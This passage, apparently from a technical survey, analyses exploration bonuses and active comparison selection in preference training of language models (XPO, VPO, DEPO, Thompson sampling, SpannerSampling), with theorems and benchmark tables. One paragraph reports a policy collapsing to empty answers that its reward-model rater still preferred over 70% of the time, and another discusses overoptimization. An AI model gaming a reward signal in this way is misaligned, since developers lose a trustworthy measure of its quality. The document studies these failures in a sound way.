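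The theorem isn't useful for estimating how many labels a project needs. In the three-response example, assume a reward range of 1, a coverability of 2.5, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and an unspecified constant of 1. The bound then requires about 860 million comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1, although a few dozen well-chosen comparisons would be enough. For a language model, the size of the policy class alone makes the bound useless. If every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights counts as a policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion, compared with 14 for a million candidates. The coverability of such a class is unknown.

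### The experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the bonus using Dong and colleagues' open-source recipe, with the same Llama 3 8B starting model, prompts and fixed 8-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. The baseline was iterative DPO, which is the same method with α set to zero. An earlier section gives the final chat scores.

| Iteration | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
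|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.79 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.10 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

The final gains on the two chat benchmarks are smaller than the differences that random seeds can produce. The math result may be more interesting, because iterative DPO ended slightly below the starting model's 73.46 on GSM8K while XPO stayed above it. Scores on four other academic benchmarks differed by less than one point.

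A simpler kind of exploration did about as well as XPO. Dong and colleagues trained their final model on the best and worst of eight responses, without any bonus, and it scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard when Xie and colleagues reran the benchmarks. XPO used a quarter as many generated responses, which saves computation. But the labels came from a model, so the comparison doesn't show how much human labeling XPO would save.

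The theorem is unchanged in the version Xie and colleagues published at ICLR 2025. The main text of that version reports no experiments and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

Zhang and colleagues have since run XPO with the same starting model and a different rater, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. XPO scored 38.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1 for iterative DPO, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.7 points. This 2.1-point gap is close to the original one, which makes it more likely that XPO gives a small real gain on this benchmark. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, XPO scored slightly lower than DPO, 8.21 against 8.29.

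### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Two other groups published similar bonuses within days of the XPO preprint in May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward model instead of the policy. They fit rewards to the comparisons but add a preference for reward functions under which the best policy would have a high value:

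$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \Big\{ \ell(r, D) - \alpha \max_\pi J_r(\pi) \Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r,D)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons and $J_r$ is the KL-regularized objective computed with the reward $r$. To fix the free constant, they require rewards to average zero under a *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ of the developer's choosing. The maximum over policies then has a closed form, and the loss becomes DPO plus the term

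$$\alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

When the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is XPO's bonus with α rescaled. Flipping the bonus's sign makes the method pessimistic, for use on a fixed dataset. The pessimistic version kept its accuracy on science questions as training continued, while DPO's accuracy declined.

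The online algorithm of Cen and colleagues samples both responses from the current policy. They assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features with weights of length at most $C$, and prove that total regret is of order

$$e^{2C + C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T},$$

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference policies' probabilities. The $\sqrt{T}$ matches ordinary bandit theory, but at $C = 1$ and β = 0.05 the exponential factor is about 3.6 billion. Xie and colleagues single out this dependence on β as the main difference from their own result. Greedy sampling without a bonus already has a guarantee with an exponential factor in 1/β, so this theorem does not show that the bonus helps at small β, where deliberate exploration matters most.

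One of their two online tests isolates the effect of the bonus. They trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the rater, and compared it directly with a model trained by online DPO. With α = 0.01, the policy with the bonus won 44.7% of comparisons, lost 41.0% and tied the rest. With α = 0.1, it won 45.0% and lost 40.7%, but its win rate fluctuated more during training.

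For the other test, Cen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one iteration of DPO and three iterations with the bonus, using 61,000 prompts split into four portions. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 14.5 points to 22.5%, and the MT-Bench score by 2.3. But these gains are relative to the starting model, and repeated rounds of plain DPO also produce large gains. Cen and colleagues took their DPO scores from another paper.

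The third method from that May, *Self-Exploring Language Models*, also adds a bonus to DPO. Cen and colleagues used its training setup for their second online test, and they interpret both SELM and XPO as versions of their own method with different calibration policies. Xie and colleagues note that SELM has no guarantee on the number of labels needed, although its experiments, like those of Cen and colleagues, showed benefits from exploration.

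### Bonuses based on past comparisons

None of these bonuses measures how uncertain the learner is about a particular response. Zhang and colleagues try to supply this in data-dependent exploration for preference optimization (DEPO), published in May 2026. It uses the uncertainty measure $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ from the previous section. The bonus that DEPO's theorem analyzes is

$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} + \rho\, \|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\right)\right],$$

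which the learner tries to make large. Here $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is the policy that supplies the second response, and ρ scales the uncertainty. Without the last term, the formula is POPO's bonus. The expression inside the brackets is an optimistic estimate of the chance that $\pi$'s response wins.

The guarantee concerns regret in win probability. If $S$ bounds the length of the reward weights and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, it is of order $\sqrt{T}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta) + e^{O(S)}\,d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for "diverse" tasks, in which the comparisons in every round cover each direction of the feature space with an average strength of at least η. The second part then becomes

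$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta}} + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\right).$$

The bound for diverse tasks, which the paper presents as an improvement on the worst case, can be better by logarithmic factors at most. The theorem assumes that Δ has a length of at most 1, so its average squared length is also at most 1. That average is spread over $d$ directions, so η is at most $1/d$, and $\sqrt{dT/\eta}$ is at least $d\sqrt{T}$.

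Training uses a different formula. Computing the bonus exactly would require fresh samples from every policy under consideration, so Zhang and colleagues evaluate a substitute on past pairs:

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y'_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_i \mid x_i)} + \hat\rho\, \|\Delta_i\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\right).$$

The scale $\hat\rho$ makes the uncertainty term about 0.02 for a typical past pair. That term doesn't depend on the policy, so it only changes how much each pair affects the weight updates. Because the term is inside a logistic function, a shift of 0.02 changes that effect by at most about 2%. The substitute bonus also grows when the policy makes the sampled response $y'_i$ more likely, whereas the theorem's bonus shrinks. If the training code follows the printed formula, the uncertainty estimate probably does little to steer exploration.

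DEPO nevertheless had the best scores on most benchmarks after three iterations. All four methods in the table started from the same Llama 3 8B model and used the same fixed reward model as the rater. The win rates also come from that reward model's judgments, on AlpacaEval prompts. The last column measures how evenly the collected comparisons spread over the feature space, where 1 is perfectly even.

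| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Win rate by the training rater | Spread of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 77.4 | 91.2% | 0.73 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 78.4 | 91.6% | 0.75 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 77.6 | 92.4% | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 78.4 | 92.8% | 0.81 |

The last column is the most direct evidence that bonuses change what raters see. The effect is small, since passive sampling already reaches 0.73. The measurement also uses the same kind of features as DEPO's uncertainty estimate.

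The gain also depends on tuning α. DEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 90.2% with α at a tenth of its default and 89.6% with α doubled, both below plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues also varied β between 0.01 and 0.1, and the final win rate stayed between 92.1% and 92.8%. They ran this test only on DEPO and adjusted α each time, so it doesn't show whether a bonus helps more as β shrinks.

The largest reported advantage is in programming, where the labels came from running the code against tests. On held-out LiveCodeBench problems, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 57.6% of the easy problems, 14.5% of the medium ones and 8.7% of the hard ones after three iterations of DPO. XPO raised each figure by less than one percentage point, while DEPO reached 62.5%, 18.8% and 9.7%. The results have no error bars, and before this training, the model had solved a larger share of the hard problems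 than of the medium ones (6.9% and 3.8%), so the scores may be noisy.

### When training misses the minimum

Theorem 3.1 applies to the policy that minimizes XPO's loss exactly. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in some features, apart from the normalizing constant, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent finds its minimum. This is because the normalizing constant cancels when DPO subtracts one log-probability from another. XPO also minimizes $\log \pi(y')$, where the constant remains, and this makes its loss non-convex, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the minimization to get harder as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most, and leave the study of the loss surface to future work. The loss becomes convex when β exceeds roughly the reward range.

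The three-response example shows what can go wrong. Hold the implied rewards of A and B at 0.6 and 0, and vary only C's. The slope of the average bonus with respect to C's implied reward is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(C) - \pi(C)\big).$$

The bonus therefore peaks where the policy gives C exactly its reference probability, and falls on both sides. With C's implied reward limited to the range from 0 to 1, the bonus is lowest at 1. But the current policy implies a reward of 0.2, on the other side of the peak, so gradient descent moves C's reward down toward 0 and makes C even rarer.

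This calculation averages over all the responses the reference policy could give. If none of the sampled reference responses were C, the slope would point in the right direction, but it would be proportional to C's current probability of one in three million, so training would make very little progress.

Restarting from the reference policy in every iteration, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. At the reference policy, the average slope of the bonus is zero for any model because training starts at the peak. In the example, the comparisons of A with B then raise A's probability, which pushes C below its reference probability, and the bonus then pushes C down further.

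A real network shares parameters among responses, so its loss surface could be easier or harder to optimize than this one. The training loss alone doesn't show which minimum a run has ended near. Xie and colleagues regard XPO as an advance because most earlier optimistic methods required constrained optimization of functions without usable gradients, while XPO's loss has gradients everywhere. But following those gradients may not lead to the policy in the theorem, and exploration through training-time bonuses has been proven not to be computationally efficient in general.

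## Choosing the most informative comparisons

The exploration bonuses in the previous section change the training objective, and gradient training may never reach the policy they favor. Another form of deliberate exploration leaves the objective unchanged. The current model writes a dozen or more answers to each prompt, and an algorithm chooses which two a rater will compare. Sixteen answers make only 120 pairs, so the algorithm can score every pair and pick the best.

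An optimistic score favors answers that might turn out to be the best, whereas an informative comparison is one the reward model would learn the most from, even if both answers are mediocre.

### Chance and ignorance

A rater's vote between two answers can be hard to predict for two reasons. Raters may disagree or find the answers about equally good, which makes the outcome close to a coin toss. The reward model may also have seen too little evidence to predict which answer raters prefer. More labels reduce only this second kind of uncertainty, called *epistemic uncertainty*.

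A single reward model does not separate the two. After the second round in the three-response example, it correctly predicts that raters prefer A to B 65% of the time, based on 375 comparisons. It also predicts that they prefer A to C 60% of the time, but this is based on no comparisons, and the true figure is 40%.

An *ensemble* can tell them apart. It consists of several reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. Suppose every member predicts that a vote will go 50–50. The result then teaches little. If half of the members predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but a single vote for the first answer shifts the odds between the two camps from even to nine to one. With $p_z$ as member $z$'s prediction and $\bar p$ as the average, the unpredictability of the vote splits into two parts:

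$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_z\big]}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

The total variance is 0.25 for both pairs. For the first pair, all of it comes from chance. For the second, 0.09 comes from chance and 0.16 from ignorance, and the vote provides about 0.53 bits of information about which of the two predictions is right.

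In the running example, suppose half of the members score C at 0.2 and half at 1. Their predictions for A against C are 60% and 40%, a variance of about 0.01. The variance for A against B, after 375 comparisons, is about 0.0006. A rule that favors high variance would therefore choose A against C over A against B, provided that C is among the candidates.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

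An ensemble is the simplest kind of *epistemic neural network*, a network whose output depends on a randomly drawn index $z$ as well as on its input. Each value of $z$ gives a complete reward function $r(x,y \mid z)$, and the spread across these functions represents the uncertainty that remains after training.

This works only if the members still disagree where data are missing. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, penalize each member for moving away from its own random starting weights. They also checked whether the disagreement was meaningful. For two votes on the same pair, a model that treats the pair as a fair coin predicts that they will agree half the time, while the ensemble split between 10% and 90% predicts that they will agree 82% of the time. Their ensemble was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on single votes, but much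 better on batches that repeated the same queries.

### Thompson sampling and variance-maximizing pairs

Dwaracherla and colleagues used the ensemble to pick comparisons. In each round, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers to each of 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An algorithm picked one pair per prompt and sent it to a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The baseline was passive sampling. A second method, Boltzmann exploration, favored answers to which a single reward model gave high scores. The other two methods used an ensemble of ten small networks, which read Gemini Nano's internal representation of each answer:

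- *Infomax* computes the variance of the predicted vote for every pair and picks the pair with the largest.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws a member at random and takes the answer that it scores highest. It then draws again until a member favors a different answer, and compares the two. After 30 failed draws it picks the second answer at random.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, tries each option about as often as it is likely to be the best, so it learns mostly about options that could be the best. Suppose all ensemble members score answer A at 0.6. Half of them score a new answer, D, at 0.5 and half at 0.7. Some score another answer, E, at 0 and the rest at 0.5. Infomax picks a pair that includes E because predictions differ most there, although learning more about E can't change which answer is best, since every member scores it below A. Double Thompson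 sampling compares A with D, since either could be the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each method of choosing comparisons by having the resulting reward model pick the best of 100 Gemini Nano answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which performed best in the end. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match passive sampling's performance after 30,000.

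On one prompt, the simulated rater slightly preferred one answer to another, choosing it 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling favored the wrong answer at some points, but its uncertainty range still included the right one, and it recovered. Boltzmann exploration had no such range and settled on the wrong answer.

The study trained only the reward model. All candidate responses came from the same Gemini Nano model, so they did not drift away from the data as they do when a policy is trained. Picking the best of 100 samples also limits how far the final answers can stray from the base model. The experiment therefore shows that choosing informative comparisons improves the reward model, but it does not test whether doing so helps a policy that is also being trained.

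### Putting the language model in the loop

Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, ran that test in March 2026. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, math and other tasks. To simulate the rater, they used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. They converted its scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and sampled each choice from them.

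They compared four algorithms, with reward models and policies of about the same size throughout.

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Pair that the rater sees | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | Two random samples | Every 400 batches (25,600 choices), restarting from the initial weights |
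| Online | Current policy | Two at random out of sixteen | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The pair out of sixteen with the largest variance | After every batch of 64 choices |

The last algorithm computes the variance across 100 ensemble members. Each member adds two small networks to the ordinary reward model: one learns from the choices, and the other keeps its random initial weights so that members go on disagreeing where they have no data. Together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The selection rule is the same as infomax, despite the algorithm's name. (In earlier bandit research, "information-directed sampling" weighs information against the expected loss from trying an option.)

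In one of their examples of the rule, a prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from lettuce and melons was positive or negative. Among sixteen answers, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

The rater's choices train only the reward model, which then trains the policy. For each prompt, the policy learns from the labeled pair and from the two answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It also trains on 64 additional prompts per batch that the rater does not label. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy from the choices without a reward model, but those versions were not competitive.

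### Preventing collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got abruptly worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but gives up performance. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal. For a sampled answer $y$ and its rival $y'$, the policy's parameters move along

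$$\Big(\hat p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction that $y$ wins. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

The algorithm processes each pair in both orders. Without ε, the two signals push the worse answer down as hard as they push the better one up. The probability that the worse answer loses may then go to text that the policy never sampled and no rater saw. Adding ε makes the upward push slightly stronger.

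That may explain why the nudge works. A constant added to every signal would cancel out on average if the samples followed the policy's exact probabilities, but the algorithm samples each token only from the five most likely. The nudge therefore tends to move probability away from unlikely tokens, where errors could otherwise accumulate over a long run.

The moving-average penalty also matters for the theory. The guarantees for greedy sampling rely on a fixed reference policy to keep the probability of every response above some minimum, which a moving average does not do.

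### Tenfold and a thousandfold

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline training reached with more than 200,000. Periodic and online training fell in between. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, that the simulated rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's. The online algorithm differs from the information-directed one mainly in how it chooses pairs, so the gap between these two is the best evidence that choosing informative pairs helps. The paper shows that gap only in a plot.

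The abstract also predicts that a million choices would match offline training on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. No one ran either experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ choices,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and extended both curves. If the exponent is $b_1$ for the information-directed algorithm and $b_2$ for offline training, the number of offline choices that matches $n$ informative ones grows like $n^{b_1/b_2}$. A tenfold gain at 20,000 choices and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230, and with a ratio of 1 it would stay at ten. The offline curve also has to hold up to a billion choices, about 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts could supply.

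The projection also assumes a curve shape that lets every algorithm's win rate climb toward 100%. Since the win rate averages Bradley–Terry probabilities, it can approach 100% only if the gap between the rater's scores for the two models' answers keeps growing. In the 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every curve seemed to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the information-directed algorithm levels off before a million choices, the gain will be smaller than projected. If offline training levels off first, at a lower win rate, it will never match the information-directed algorithm however many labels it uses, and the ratio will be meaningless.

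The measured tenfold gain has a different weakness, which is that the same simulated rater supplies the training choices and scores the final policy. The evaluation uses new prompts, but the rater is still prone to the same mistakes. An algorithm that learns the rater's preferences faster also learns its errors faster, and both raise the win rate. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization only because they scored policies with a different model from the one they optimized. Asghari and colleagues show one math problem that the information-directed policy solves and the offline policy gets wrong, but they report no scores from an independent judge. A later section on labeling costs discusses further questions about simulated raters.

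A reviewer in the newsletter The Weekly Salt (*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*) considers the efficiency gain solid within the simulator but doubts that the scaling law would hold for real annotators, other prompts or stronger base models. The study would be hard to replicate because its prompts are internal and Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

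### Active selection for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so researchers have looked for other signs that a comparison would be informative. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an early method, active preference learning (APL), which chooses prompts by the entropy of the model's answers and pairs by how certain the model's implied preference is. Entropy measures how varied the answers are, not how uncertain the model is about preferences. For example, a request for a poem allows many different answers even if the model predicts raters' tastes perfectly.

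*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses the model's predicted probability to decide whether to ask a rater to compare a pair of responses. If the model is confident about a pair, it trains on its own prediction instead of a rater's label. This saves labels on easy pairs, but if the model is confident but wrong, it trains on its own mistake and no rater has a chance to correct it.

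Other methods use the geometry of the regret theorems, in which Δ is the difference between two answers' feature vectors. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares several such rules on a frozen language model with a trainable linear reward on top. Active preference optimization (APO) picks the pair with the largest uncertainty $\|\Delta\|_{H^{-1}}$, where the matrix $H$ adds up past comparisons, each weighted by $p(1-p)$ for its predicted vote $p$. D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of $H$. A new comparison multiplies the determinant by

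$$1 + p(1-p)\,\|\Delta\|_{H^{-1}}^2,$$

so D-optimal design also takes into account how much a vote can reveal. Of two pairs with equal uncertainty, it prefers one with a predicted vote of 50%, which has a weight of 0.25, to one at 90%, with a weight of 0.09.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the language model being trained. It argues that a separate uncertainty model would select the same comparisons for every language model, whereas its experiments show that different models benefit from different data. *AERO* (2026) returns to a separate ensemble, in which each member picks the candidate it rates highest from several, and uses the members' disagreement to allocate a limited number of labels.

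Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, object that all these measures describe the model's uncertainty, not the user's. The model may be uncertain about a pair even though the user's earlier choices already imply the answer. They score those earlier comparisons on several dimensions with lightweight automated checkers and use the scores to decide which responses to compare next. With the same number of queries, their method beat strong competing methods on several families of language models.

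### Random pairs as a baseline

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested APL against random pairs in online DPO. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with simulated raters that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and gave both methods the same labeling budget. APL had no consistent advantage. With GPT-5-mini as the rater on harmlessness data, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting model 85% of the time with random pairs and 66% with APL. APL also made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9.

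APL did help in unstable runs. With a weak reward model as the rater, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks under random selection and less than half a point under APL. Under random selection, the model collapsed on some random seeds.

The same experiments show that a rater's win rate may reveal little about answer quality. In one run with a safety-focused reward model as the rater, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 206 characters to zero. After 500 steps, all sixteen sampled answers were empty, yet the rater still preferred the trained model over 70% of the time. Nothing suggests a similar collapse in Asghari and colleagues' study, which used a much larger rater and produced coherent sample answers, but only a check independent of the rater would rule out subtler ones.

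Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It favors prompts with varied answers and pairs with a large gap in implied reward, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Their negative result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) did test ensembles. Thirty open-weight models wrote answers to each prompt, an ensemble predicted the answers' rewards, and a selection rule chose a pair for a language model to judge. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labeled pairs with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. They scored the DPO model on four benchmarks of math, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward model on RewardBench 2. The table gives gains over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences below 0.008 in the first column of numbers and 0.02 in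 the second may be noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Small Qwen model against large one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random pairs on both measures, and infomax did worse than random pairs for DPO. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose favor pairs with a wide gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes two random draws from the ensemble and pairs the answer one ranks highest with the answer the other ranks lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer would beat the other by the most if the ensemble's uncertainty were resolved in that answer's favor. With either rule,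 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better DPO model than 60,000 random ones.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reversal to how DPO learns. Double Thompson sampling finds two strong answers, and a model learns little from a noisy choice between them. A clearly better and a clearly worse answer show it how to change. The last row of the table supports this explanation. The method there always pairs answers from Qwen 3 models of 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and needs no judge, yet it gave the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model.

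The benchmarks also avoid the circularity of evaluating a model with the same rater whose preferences trained it. DeltaUCB's advantage over random pairs is uneven. It is 0.20 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 0.08 on truthfulness, but less than 0.02 on math and slightly negative on instruction following.

Asghari and colleagues' design fits this explanation better than it first appears. Their rater judges the most uncertain pair, which improves the reward model, while the policy also trains on the pair with the widest gap in predicted reward. DPO must use the same comparison for both purposes. Infomax may also have performed better than in 2024 because the candidates came from an improving policy, so fewer queries went to answers already known to be poor. Neither Oh's nor Melikidze's group repeated the experiment, and Asghari and colleagues didn't compare their rule with double Thompson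 sampling, so both explanations remain untested.

### The pool of candidates

A selection method can only choose among answers that a model has written. In the three-response example, 100 samples from the reference policy, as in the 2024 study, would include C for about one prompt in ten. Sixteen samples from a trained policy that underrates C would include it for about one prompt in 190,000, or roughly once in Asghari and colleagues' training set. Sampling from only the five most likely tokens can rule out an answer if even one of its tokens ranks sixth or lower.

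Taking answers from thirty different models widens the pool, but Tang and colleagues found that policies learn less from pairs in which neither answer is one they might have written themselves. An answer can't be chosen for comparison until some model generates it, even if the reward-model ensemble would disagree about it more than about any other.

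## Responses the pretrained model almost never produces

If the pretrained model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good response to a prompt, sixteen samples have about a 16-in-a-million chance of including it. No rule for choosing among the sixteen can raise that chance.

Drawing more samples helps, since three million draws have a 95% chance of including the response. Raters need not read all of them, so the extra work is mostly computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and samples separately and ask how far each can be reduced.

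### Two costs and two coefficients

They study policies that reweight the reference policy according to $d$ features of the response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}.$$

If the true reward is linear in the features, the best regularized policy has this form, as does a language model whose layers are all frozen except the last. A label is a numerical reward for one response. A sample is a response drawn from a model, and the learner finds out a response's features only by drawing it.

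Foster and colleagues write the base-model coverage coefficient, which is 749 in the three-response example, as $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*)$. Xie and colleagues use $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)$ for the coverability of a whole policy class. The two quantities can differ greatly. In the two-response problem where online DPO fails, coverability is at most 2 for any β, but the coverage coefficient is about 520 at β = 0.02. The guarantee for XPO bounds the number of labels in terms of coverability, while the results below bound the number of samples in terms of the coverage coefficient.

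### How many samples are unavoidable

An algorithm can learn from few labels even when coverage is poor. With numerical rewards, XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, however rarely the reference policy produces good responses. This bound counts only labels and assumes that XPO's loss can be minimized.

Foster and colleagues prove that samples are a different matter. Their lower bound concerns one prompt with $Y$ possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. Any algorithm that reliably gets close to the best policy must either label at least $Y/8$ responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

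$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^\star \right\},$$

where $C^\star$ is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm is supposed to handle.

In the proof, one response earns a reward of 1 and many others earn 0. The reference policy almost always gives a response that earns 0 and only rarely gives the rewarded one. All the other responses have features of zero, so the learner gets no information about the rewarded response until it appears. The learner can either guess values of θ until one points to the rewarded response, which takes a number of guesses exponential in $d$, or keep drawing from the reference policy, which takes about $C^\star$ draws.

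With enough features ($d$ of at least $1/\beta^3$, or 8,000 at β = 0.05), the first term drops out. Foster and colleagues then summarize the result as the minimum of the coverage coefficient and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. This summary leaves out constants in the exponent that make a large difference. At β = 0.05, the coefficient can be as large as 485 million, but the exact bound never exceeds about 22,000 samples.

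Two features of the setup may make the problem harder than it is in practice. The hidden response has nothing in common with any other, so training on other responses or prompts doesn't help the learner find it. The learner also doesn't see the probabilities that the model assigns to its samples, which are available from real language models. Foster and colleagues expect that a lower bound would be harder to prove if the learner could see them.

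### SpannerSampling

The SpannerSampling algorithm needs few labels, but its sample count grows with the coverage coefficient, which is unavoidable under the lower bound. It draws every candidate from the reference policy, never directly from a trained one. Its first phase builds a "spanner", a small set of labeled pairs that covers the directions in feature space that the best policy uses.

1. For each prompt, draw one pair of responses after another from the reference policy.
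2. Compute the uncertainty $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ of each pair, as in the regret theorems, from the pairs kept so far.
3. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, request labels for both responses, keep the pair and go on to the next prompt. Otherwise discard the pair without labeling it.

The second phase learns a policy.

4. Fit the reward weights to all the labels.
5. Draw a response $y'$ from the reference policy. Score any other response by its predicted reward relative to $y'$, but set the score to zero if the pair's uncertainty exceeds ν.
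6. Draw a second response from the policy that these scores imply. To do so, keep drawing candidates from the reference policy and accept each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, until one is accepted.
7. Label both responses, add them to the data and return to step 4.

The result is a random choice among the policies from the second phase.

Developers can draw as many samples as they like in the first phase without using more labels. Each kept pair reduces the uncertainty along its direction, so only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold. Drawing more samples only reduces the chance of missing a direction.

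Step 5 ignores predictions that the spanner doesn't support, which keeps the number of draws in step 6 close to the best policy's coverage coefficient. Otherwise, an incorrect reward estimate could favor responses that the reference policy almost never gives, and the sampler would discard enormous numbers of candidates.

In the three-response example, a threshold of 0.1 yields about 100 labeled A–B pairs and 100 labeled A–C pairs. Getting that many A–C pairs takes about 100,000 samples from the reference policy. Labeling every pair would have taken about 100,000 labels instead of 400. The trained policy from the second round of collection would be a much worse source of candidates, because it produces C far less often than the reference policy does.

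Theorem 3.1 in the paper bounds both costs. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$T_{\text{label}} \approx \frac{R_{\max}^2\, d^2}{\beta \min\{\varepsilon, \beta\}}, \qquad T_{\text{sample}} \approx C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*)\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\; T_{\text{label}}^2.$$

The number of labels does not depend on coverage. With 10 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and β and ε both set to 0.05, the formula gives 40,000 labels. With the example's coverage coefficient, it also gives about 480 trillion samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the sample count can be reduced, and their paper contains no experiments.

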